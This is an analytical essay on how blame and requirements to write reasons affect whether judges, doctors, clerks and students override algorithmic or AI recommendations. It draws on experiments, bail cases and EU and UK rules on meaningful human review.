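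Blame may push the two groups of officials in different directions. New York's board, like a bail judge, can expect more blame for a release that goes wrong than for a needless refusal, so requiring reasons for refusals works against a bias it probably already has. Spanish police are more likely to be criticized for giving a murdered woman too little protection than for giving another woman too much. The ban on lowering a risk level therefore prevents a mistake that most officers already had reason to avoid, while the extra work of a higher level still gives them a reason not to raise a low one.

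## Who is blamed: surveys, mock juries and elected judges

Much of the worry about one-sided justification rules assumes that people blame an official more for a mistake made by overriding a recommendation than for the same mistake made by following one. McLaughlin and Spiess built this assumption into their model, and Albright inferred from the behaviour of Kentucky's judges that a recommendation protects them from blame. Experiments can test the assumption more directly by describing a disaster to people and varying what the algorithm had advised. Their results suggest that it holds fairly well for jurors in malpractice cases but not for the general public. The evidence on voters and employers is thinner.

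### What the public thinks of the judge

In an experiment that began in 2021, researchers asked 2,765 American adults about a judge sentencing a man for repeat drunk driving. The judge gives the man probation instead of prison, and the man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected. Everyone rated the judge's blame on a ten-point scale.

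Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. People blamed the judge slightly more when it had recommended probation. Blame was 9 percent of the scale higher for a judge who followed the algorithm, and 6 percent higher for one who overrode it, than for a judge who decided alone. The difference between following and overriding could be due to chance, and it made no clear difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer. People did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. The advice also had no effect on whether they would vote for the judge.

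The researchers repeated the comparison in March 2022 with 1,423 people. Both increases were smaller this time, and chance could explain them.

Blame varied with respondents' trust in experts. When the judge had overridden the algorithm, the respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 percent more blame than those with the least. Only the most trusting, a minority of the sample, blamed the overriding judge more than a judge who had decided alone. This may not reassure an official, because the managers who bought a risk tool probably trust it more than most people do and have more influence over her career.

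The researchers also looked into why following the algorithm didn't help. People who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who said so assigned more blame. One respondent wrote that judges "hold the office". This explanation is plausible but tentative, since the 2022 experiment found no clear increase in blame to explain.

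The story covers only one kind of mistake, a release that ends in a death. Nobody rated a judge who had needlessly jailed a harmless man, so the experiments provide little evidence about officials who override a tool to be harsher. The judge in the story also didn't have to write a reason for rejecting the advice. A signed explanation might have made the override look more careful, or given people something to criticize.

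### Doctors in front of a mock jury

Jurors in a malpractice case have to decide whether a doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, which is a narrower question than how much they blame the doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) put the jurors' question to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the study's checks.

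Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepts or rejects its advice. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher number means a lower risk of liability.

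In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added two German groups. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The table gives the average ratings.

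| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether it was the standard dose or the high one. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised the score by 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI had nearly twice the effect of choosing the standard dose.

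By 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points to American participants' ratings, about a third of its earlier effect. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern was the same as before, but a doctor deciding whether to overrule a machine would also care about the size of the effect. The German physicians were more lenient overall, and the AI's support clearly affected their ratings only when the dose was unusual, adding 0.76 points. These answers are about three years old, and views of medical AI may well have changed since.

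Every doctor in these stories had AI, so the ratings can't show whether following its advice protects a doctor or rejecting it harms her. A radiology experiment led by Michael Bernstein can show this because it included a doctor who worked without AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest.

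In the brain case, slightly more than 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That share was about 6 points lower, at 50 percent, when the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleeding, and almost 20 points higher, at nearly 75 percent, when only the radiologist missed it. Even with 260 people in each group, a 6-point gap could be due to chance, so the evidence that overriding the AI increases blame is much stronger than the evidence that following it reduces blame.

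Some jurors also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it calls clear that actually contain an abnormality. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, only a third of these jurors sided with the patient. Perhaps they reasoned that if an AI that seldom misses a bleed had missed this one, it must have been hard to see. Bernstein says knowing the error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI.

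### A second look at the scan

How a radiologist reaches her decision also affects whether jurors blame her. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. She either read the scan once, after seeing the warning, or read it first without the AI and then again with the warning. Of the jurors told that she read it once, 74.7 percent found that she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 52.9 percent of those told that she read it twice.

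In both versions, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors were more lenient when she had read the scan twice, even though she missed the bleed both times, seemingly because they gave her credit for forming her own view. Reading every scan twice takes time, and according to AJMC (2026), a medical news site, nobody knows whether it would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the problem.

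If evidence of care persuades jurors, a well-completed override form might protect a doctor. A hospital that asks for reasons only when staff reject the AI's advice would have a record of careful thought for the overrides but none for the cases in which a doctor followed bad advice. Bernstein and his colleagues didn't test the effect of written reasons, so this is a guess.

Overriding an AI can lower a doctor's legal risk even if jurors punish overrides. Tobia and colleagues point out that her risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose jurors would find against her 75 percent of the time if she overrode the AI and the patient was harmed, and 50 percent of the time if she followed it and the patient was harmed. She thinks the AI's advice has a 20 percent chance of harming this patient and her own plan a 10 percent chance. Her chance of losing a lawsuit is then 10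 percent if she follows the AI (half of 20) and 7.5 percent if she overrides it. With these jurors, an override has to reduce the chance of harm by more than a third to reduce her legal risk. If it would reduce that chance by only a quarter, she would face less legal risk by following the AI, even though its advice is more likely to harm the patient.

### Why jurors and the public differ

Everyone in these experiments knew that someone had died or suffered harm. The advice looked right in hindsight whenever the official or doctor overrode it, and wrong whenever she followed it. Since jurors and the public both had this hindsight, it doesn't explain why jurors punish overrides more than the public does.

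The standard they applied is a better explanation. A mock juror has to decide whether a radiologist did what a competent radiologist would have done, and the AI's correct warning is evidence that the bleed was visible on the scan. An algorithm's advice to imprison a drunk driver is weaker evidence against a judge, because it suggests that the driver was risky but not that a competent judge would have known he would kill someone. People also expect judges to use their own judgement, and some seem to blame a judge who doesn't.

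The claim is best supported for jurors who hear that a doctor rejected a correct warning. Even then, it matters who the defendant is. In Spain, families sue the state over a mistaken risk level, not the police officer who accepted it, so an officer there has less reason than an American doctor to fear a court.

### Judges before an election

Voters are a different audience because they can remove a judge without deciding whether a decision was reasonable. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019 and 55 judges, of whom 17 were up for re-election in 2017. They followed these 17 and the other judges each quarter, so that a change affecting the whole court wouldn't look like an effect of the election.

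The algorithm recommended detaining a fifth of the defendants, and the judges released 67 percent of those people before trial. But just before the election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow its recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to their usual habits shortly afterwards.

Fear of the voters is the natural explanation, because a judge whose view of the evidence had changed would be unlikely to change it back a few months later. But a judge who fears a bad headline before an election might detain more people who look dangerous, whether or not an algorithm had labelled them. One could separate this from fear of overriding the algorithm by comparing defendants just above and just below the score at which the tool recommends detention, as Albright did in Kentucky. If judges became harsher mainly with those just above that score, the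 recommendation itself would be influencing them.

The extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively. They may be right, but even a real benefit would have been hard to detect. If the release rate for high-risk defendants fell by 10 percentage points, the additional people detained would make up only 2 percent of all defendants. If 40 percent of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the overall rate of misconduct would fall by 0.8 percentage points.

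The study measures what judges did, not how voters would have responded. The survey respondents who read about the drunk driver were no less willing to vote for a judge who had overridden the algorithm, but an opponent's campaign advert could emphasize the words "high risk" much more than the survey did.

### The newspaper rule

Judges talk about the news a good deal. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts between July 2022 and July 2023. Judges in one county had a rule named after the local newspaper. One of them defined it as not wanting to be in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. Another judge said her worst nightmare was letting someone out on a lower bond and then learning that they had hurt somebody.

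Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the" score and added a few routine words about the case. One judge interrupted a public defender who was citing a man's low score and ordered the man detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The judge had told Esthappan earlier that the tool overlooked such weapons, so her objection to the score may have been sincere.

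Esthappan emphasises that the scores helped judges to justify punishment, but in one of his examples a judge used them to justify leniency. The judge admitted that he sometimes cited the score when he had decided to release a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. The score gave him cover, much as Albright supposes. This suggests that some judges expect a low score to satisfy an angry person in the courtroom, but it doesn't show whether a low score does.

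Esthappan concludes that judges take a political risk when they release someone against a high score, but not when they are harsher than a score suggests. This fits the election results. As applied to voters, the claim therefore has some support only for decisions more lenient than the score. That support comes from how judges behave and what they fear, not from any count of judges who lost their seats.

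### Bail in Milwaukee

In November 2021, Darrell Brooks drove an SUV through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, killing six people. A few days earlier, he had left jail on $1,000 bail in neighbouring Milwaukee County, where prosecutors had charged him with allegedly running over the mother of his child. NBC26 reported in *Waukesha suspect’s assessment peppered with red flags* that a pretrial assessment had given him high scores for the risk of both missing court and committing new crimes.

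The day after the parade, District Attorney John Chisholm called his own office's bail request "inappropriately low" and inconsistent with the risk assessment (*Statement Re: Darrell E. Brooks*, 2021). The statement sounded as though a prosecutor had seen a warning and rejected it.

The assistant prosecutor hadn't seen the assessment because it wasn't in the computer when she needed it, Chisholm later told county supervisors, according to Urban Milwaukee's *DA Blames ‘Human Error’ for Waukesha Parade Attack Suspect’s Bail*. She was in the middle of a jury trial and had two dozen other felony cases to review. She saw that Brooks's bail in an earlier case was $500 and doubled it. The earlier amount was a poor measure of how dangerous he was, since the court had cut it from $7,500 when it couldn't give him the speedy trial he had demanded.

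A court commissioner, Cedric Cornwall, then accepted the $1,000. FOX6 Milwaukee's *Darrell Brooks trial* reports that the record of the hearing is lost, so his reasons may never be known. At least one of the two officials therefore did not meaningfully override the assessment, and nobody can show that the other overrode it knowingly.

Wisconsin's constitution further complicates the criticism because it lets judges set cash bail only to make sure that a defendant returns to court, not to protect the public (Amari, 2022, *Wisconsin debates cash bail changes in wake of Waukesha parade tragedy*). Brooks's high score for missing court would have supported a larger sum, but his high score for new crimes, which mattered most in hindsight, was not a lawful reason to ask for more money.

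This did little to protect the district attorney, Chisholm. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that fourteen Republican state legislators asked the governor to remove him. The effort failed when a lawyer hired by the governor's administration found that a complaint against Chisholm didn't meet the legal standard, according to FOX6 Milwaukee's *Milwaukee County district attorney complaint invalid*.

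It is hard to say how much the assessment added to the anger. One state senator blamed the low bail that "soft-on-crime judges and DAs" were setting, a complaint he could have made without any score. If the score had been low, Chisholm could have pointed to it, but six people would still have died and the bail would still have been $1,000. Judging by the surveys, a low score wouldn't have spared him much blame.

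### What employers do

The court moved Cornwall to small claims and children's cases indefinitely, while the assistant prosecutor kept her job, at least at first, according to TMJ4's *Court Commissioner who set low bail for Waukesha Parade suspect reassigned indefinitely*. The chief judge didn't say whether the reassignment was a punishment, and Cornwall had only been filling in for a colleague on criminal cases.

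TMJ4 also reviewed the 153 criminal cases in which Cornwall had set bail that year. He had set it at $1,000 or less in 15 domestic abuse cases, five of them felonies, including Brooks's. The district attorney's office had publicly called only Brooks's bail too low. The other four felony defendants may have been less dangerous, but the obvious difference is that nobody had died in their cases.

Other employers have reacted in opposite ways. Detroit's police disciplined a detective who had followed a false facial recognition match, whereas naviHealth reportedly threatened to fire staff whose patients stayed longer than its tool predicted, whether or not the extra days did any harm. An employer that measures how often staff agree with a tool can punish overrides directly, while one that reacts only to disasters may punish whoever made the last decision, whatever the tool advised. Some employers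 therefore blame people for overriding and others don't, and staff may not know which kind they work for until something goes wrong.

### Blame that officials expect

An official decides before anyone has blamed her, so she responds to the blame she expects. If she thinks the public would blame her more for overriding the tool than for following it, she will defer to it in marginal cases, even if she is wrong about the public.

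For this reason, the drunk-driving experiments don't refute Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky. Judges there might have followed recommendations because they expected cover, even if a real tragedy would have shown them that they had none. (A recommendation that the legislature has written into law may also be a better shield than an algorithm's advice alone.)

Such a mistake could last a whole career. Disasters are rare. In Milwaukee County, 98 percent of people released to pretrial supervision whose cases ended in 2017 committed no new violent crime, according to figures Amari cites. A judge will therefore have little experience of her own to learn from and will rely on cases in the news, nearly all of which are releases that went wrong. If she always defers to the tool, she never finds out how people would have reacted to an override.

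Radiologists' fear of being blamed may be more accurate. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong reasons not to contradict AI, since a disagreement that proves wrong "will be used against" them. The mock jurors' responses in his experiments support this. He added that this caution leads to needless tests and anxiety for patients. However, he was describing the pressures on radiologists, and neither experiment measured how often they give in to them.

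Researchers could test whether officials' fears are exaggerated by giving judges the story of the drunk driver and asking them to predict the public's answers. If the judges expected much more blame for overriding than people assign, a court could show them the results. The same test might show that radiologists' fears are justified. A hospital would then have to change what jurors hear, for instance by having the doctor record her own reading before she sees the AI's.

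Employers could do something similar with their own records. An agency that has never punished anyone for a reasonable override could say so and report how many overrides it has reviewed. That would reassure clerks who are afraid of being punished by their managers, but it wouldn't help judges whose concern is criticism in the local paper.

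## What having to write a reason does: forecasting, prescribing and drug alerts

Officials who have to justify an override usually face other pressures too. Polish clerks knew that the software recorded every change, and federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval. To isolate the effect of having to write a reason, researchers have to add or remove that requirement and change nothing else. They have tried this with forecasters, doctors and students. Hospitals provide a lot of evidence that is less controlled, because many ask for a reason when a doctor overrides a drug warning.

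### Forecasters who had to ask first

A company that predicts its monthly sales with a statistical formula may still need people to correct the forecasts. The formula extends the pattern of past sales, so it can't allow for a promotion planned for March. But someone who is free to raise the forecast for March may well tinker with April and May too. Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, cites earlier research that found people make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts and ignore forecasts that would be a good base for an adjustment.

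Goodwin tested three remedies. The first made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third had them enter an adjustment, such as "add 20", instead of a new forecast. People made better use of the statistical forecasts and were more accurate under the first two remedies, while the third was less successful.

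Recording a reason for every change is a one-sided justification rule, and here it helped. Having to ask for a change also helped, even though people didn't have to give a reason. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra step, which is enough to put off someone who was only going to tinker. The changes that these remedies prevented must have been harmful overall, as with the weak team whose overrides were mostly wrong.

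The result may not carry over to work where good reasons are hard to put into words. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. They found that staff deliberately overruled the software, partly because their senses and knowledge of the situation let them account for things it left out. An experienced baker might struggle to explain such a judgement in a text box, so requiring a reason could discourage a good correction.

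### Antibiotics for colds

Antibiotics don't cure colds or flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In a trial published in 2016, researchers tested three ways of reducing these prescriptions among 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the measures for 18 months.

Under the first measure, the software prompted clinicians to justify prescribing an antibiotic for a cold, flu or acute bronchitis, but not to justify withholding one. They typed the reason into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. The second measure was a regular email that compared a clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. The third suggested other treatments on the screen. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits for these illnesses,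 where guidelines advised against doing so.

| | Start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |

The last of these differences could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. The written reason had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the 18-point fall from 23.2 to 5.2 percent suggests, because prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control group, whose clinicians had received the same teaching about the guidelines.

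*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an earlier, smaller pilot trial of the same measures. The antibiotic prescribing rate for such illnesses fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but the researchers couldn't link the fall to any of the three measures.

The effect of requiring a written reason mostly disappeared in the year after the main trial ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among clinicians who no longer had to give reasons, while it fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent in the control group. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Among clinicians who had received the emails, the rate rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 percent and stayed clearly below the control group's.

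The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, whereas the emails had never depended on a prompt. They also thought the emails might have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. Requiring a written reason seems to have worked mainly by making clinicians pause when prescribing, since more of the effect should have lasted if it had taught them something. A practice that wants the benefit therefore has to keep the prompts in place.

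### Drug warnings

When a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with another one the patient takes, hospital software often shows a warning, which is in effect a recommendation not to prescribe. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, and many hospitals ask for a reason only if the doctor overrides it.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of about 80 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. Another review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90 percent.

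Requiring a reason doesn't seem to make clinicians override fewer drug warnings. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 3.1 million warnings shown during 2016 at ten American healthcare organisations. Two of the ten required a reason for every override, and their clinicians overrode 93 and 90 percent of the warnings. At the other eight, where reasons were optional, the combined rate was also 90 percent. The comparison is observational, and the organisations may have differed in which interactions they warned about. But if requiring a reason deterred many overrides, some sign of it would probably appear in a sample this large.

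Seven of the ten organisations also offered menu options that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every kind of warning. Clinicians chose an irrelevant option about 85,000 times, in 4 percent of the overrides for which they gave a reason. Wright and colleagues left typed reasons out of their count, partly because earlier work had found confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in such text.

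Typed reasons can be worse than those selected from a menu. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden warnings of various kinds at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 38 percent of them. For another 43 percent they selected "physician approved override", which does not explain why the physician approved. They typed a reason only 13,461 times, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

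Clinicians may give a sensible reason for an override and then not act on it. About 40 percent of the reasons in Wright and colleagues' data were promises to monitor the patient or take precautions. Only one of the ten organisations let clinicians order such precautions from the warning itself, and only for a few interactions. Otherwise, a clinician who promised a blood test had to remember to order it separately. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) checked the charts of American primary care patients for 121 overrides in which the clinician had promised to monitor as recommended, and found that the monitoring took place in 43.

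### Why the antibiotic prompt worked better

Doctors had to give a reason in both settings, but the antibiotic guideline was nearly always right and the drug warnings are often wrong. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) studied more than 150,000 warnings about drug allergies, a related kind of alert. Clinicians overrode 81 percent of the warnings for hospital patients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96 percent of all overrides appropriate. If that share also holds for hospital patients, about 78 of every 100 of their warnings advised against a drug the doctor was right to prescribe. Requiring a reason in those cases cannot improve the decision and takes the doctor at least a few seconds.

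The share of overrides that are inappropriate varies more for warnings about drug interactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a range from 3.2 percent in one study to over 90 percent in another. Where most overrides are inappropriate, requiring a reason ought to help. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it, and if the system accepts a typed space as a reason, she doesn't have to think about the warning.

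A doctor also gives up more by obeying a mistaken drug warning than by not prescribing an antibiotic for a cold. The patient with a cold loses nothing of medical value, so the nuisance of explaining the prescription can be enough to change the doctor's mind. But if she cancels a heart drug to avoid typing a reason, the patient may suffer. Few doctors would find the heart drug a difficult decision, so a little extra effort is unlikely to sway them. Giving a reason can also take almost no effort, as it did for a Kentucky judge who said "flight risk" on the phone.

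Whether anyone will read the reason may also matter. In the antibiotic trial, a doctor who gave in to a patient's demands had to write a reason in the record that a colleague might see, and "patient insisted" is embarrassing to sign. Wright and colleagues note that other users often can't see the reasons for overriding a drug warning.

But doctors don't always give useful reasons, even when someone will read them. At six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the software sent each reason to the pharmacist who had to approve the prescription, and it required a reason for overriding warnings about the most serious interactions. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined a year of these records and found no reason for 53 percent of the serious warnings that doctors had overridden, probably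 because the software accepted a press of the space bar as an answer. Including the blanks, only 20 percent of the entries would have helped the pharmacist. The doctors may have assumed that the pharmacist could look at the patient's records anyway, or have seen no point in answering a warning they considered irrelevant.

The reasons people write for overriding alerts, even rude ones, can help identify faulty alerts when somebody reads them. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, a student researcher reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed by chance that some comments pointed to such faults. The group's researchers then examined the comments systematically. In *Cranky comments*, they report malfunctions in 26 percent of all the alert rules in use and suggest that a hospital with little money could search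 for comments containing irritable words.

This supports the Home Office's argument that reasons for rejections help it find faults in its rules. But the hospital had been collecting reports of such faults without noticing them. Requiring a reason produces useful information only if the organisation also pays someone to read the answers and fix the rules.

### Answering for accuracy

Instead of making people justify overriding a tool, an organisation can hold them accountable for their overall accuracy. The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people held accountable in this way made fewer automation errors, such as following an automated aid when it was mistaken.

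Someone in that position can expect questions about a bad recommendation she accepted as well as about a bad override, so her safest course is to find out which choice is right. An override form gives her no such reason to check a recommendation she is about to accept.

The emails in the antibiotic trial were closer to this kind of accountability than the written reasons were. They gave each clinician her overall rate of inappropriate prescribing, without requiring her to defend any single prescription. An antibiotic for a cold is a mistake whether or not software flags it, so she could improve her rate only by prescribing better or by recording a different diagnosis. naviHealth's reported target also concerned a total, but staff could meet it by agreeing with wrong predictions.

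Accuracy is harder to measure in many of the other cases than in prescribing, where a medical practice can count the antibiotics it prescribes for colds. A court can't count its needless detentions, so holding judges to account only for the mistakes it can see would push them towards detention.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which students had to give reasons for accepting an AI's advice as well as for rejecting it. Each student, in a data science course at an American university, wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from a language model for improving it. The researchers had arranged for four suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. One of the flawed ones recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references.

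The main comparison involved 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and half also had to write a brief reason for every decision. The table shows the share of suggestions students accepted.

| | Sound suggestions | Flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 81% | 65% |
| Reasons for accepting and rejecting | 86% | 41% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but the fall for flawed ones is too large to be explained that way. If rejecting a sound suggestion also counts as a mistake, the average student made about 3.4 mistakes in eight decisions when they didn't have to write reasons and about 2.2 when they did.

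The effort of writing can't explain this, though it might explain deference in a job centre. The students had to write a reason whichever button they chose, so the requirement gave them little incentive to prefer either. Likewise, in the model of the bail judge, adding the same fixed effort k to both choices doesn't change her limit. Having to write seems to have made the students examine the suggestions more closely.

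Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the reasons themselves or the extra time had this effect. Students who didn't simply accept every suggestion typically spent about two minutes on their decisions when they didn't have to give reasons and about five when they did. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, but suspicion alone should have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't.

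Many of the reasons were as thin as those in the hospitals. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the 64 students who had to give reasons rejected the dubious theory and mentioned a factual problem with it. More often, those who rejected it wrote that it didn't fit their argument. Ten of the 64 accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 20 of the 65 who gave no reasons, though chance could explain the difference.

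The students' decisions still improved, so a thin reason in the file doesn't prove that the requirement had no effect on its writer, although it will be of little use to later readers. The size of the improvement may differ in an office, because half of the suggestions the students saw were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, and a caseworker has to write reasons all day instead of eight times in one class.

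The experiment also doesn't test a one-sided rule. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare requiring reasons for accepting AI advice, for rejecting it and for both. Tao and colleagues knew of only one earlier study in education that had people justify these decisions. Students in that study logged their reasons as part of a wider course on working with AI, so the log's effect couldn't be separated from that of the rest of the course.

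A suitable experiment would need four groups, one for each of the three requirements and one that gives no reasons. The group that explains only rejections would be the most informative for an agency. A student in that group who is unsure about an unfamiliar theory could avoid writing by accepting it, but she might also look at it more carefully because she knows she may have to explain herself. If this group accepted more flawed suggestions than the group that gave no reasons, the burden of writing would have outweighed any benefit from thinking harder. If it accepted fewer, a one-sided rule could be better than no rule, though requiring reasons for both choices might still be better than either.

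## Laws and designs that try to even out the burden

An organisation that asks staff for reasons when they reject a recommendation could also ask when they accept one. No law on human review in the EU, the UK or Colorado directly requires this. Their main test is whether a person really took part in the decision. An agency or employer that has to prove this needs evidence about the recommendations its staff accepted, and a rule that requires reasons only for rejections doesn't produce any.

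### The power to override and the cost of using it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many that employers, benefits offices and immigration authorities use. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stay aware of automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

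The article doesn't limit how much work an override can require. A system with one click for "accept" and a long form for "reject" would probably comply, because the official can still reject. A regulator might object that the form encourages the over-reliance that staff are supposed to watch for, but the article doesn't mention forms or reasons.

One paragraph of Article 14 does require extra work to accept a system's output. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as an image of their face, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a hotline worker needs a second person's approval to drop a flagged call but not to pursue it. EU or national law can exempt police and immigration authorities from the two-person rule, even though these are the authorities that might detain someone because of a false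 match.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Adding a person to the process isn't enough to avoid the restriction. Under European guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page by the Spanish regulator AEPD, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

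Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings, and the company had not told them the decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved.

The UK has replaced its version of the rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which allow more of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Under Article 22C, in force since February 2026, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the articles apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. An official's click on "accept" can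 therefore determine whether someone has these rights, which is why the complaint about IPIC depends so much on that click.

Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. The parallel provision for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, says that anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Organisations have an obvious reason to overstate their staff's involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) observes that many classify their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. It also cites research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 percent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often anyone disagreed with the AI.

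### What regulators advise about reasons

Regulators' guidance is more specific about reasons than the laws are, but it isn't consistent. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, comes closest to treating following and overriding an algorithm equally. It suggests training reviewers so that they are "able to provide a justification for accepting or rejecting the outcome". An office could follow this advice and still use a form that requires reasons only for overrides, because reviewers can be able to justify a choice without having to write the justification down. Some respondents wanted the authority to consider how far a reviewer must be able to justify a decision, according to the summary *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The authority announced its final guidance in July 2025.

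The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) instead leans towards placing the burden on overrides. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS writes that operators might need to give feedback or an explanation if they reject an output, but doesn't suggest the same for accepting one. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, likewise asks whether they record and analyse all overrides.

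Two other items on the checklist do cover acceptances. One is evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds and justification. The other is an audit by the institution of a sample of its decision logs, for example 10 percent. If staff make 200 decisions and override the algorithm in 5 percent of them, a random 10 percent sample will contain about 19 acceptances and one override.

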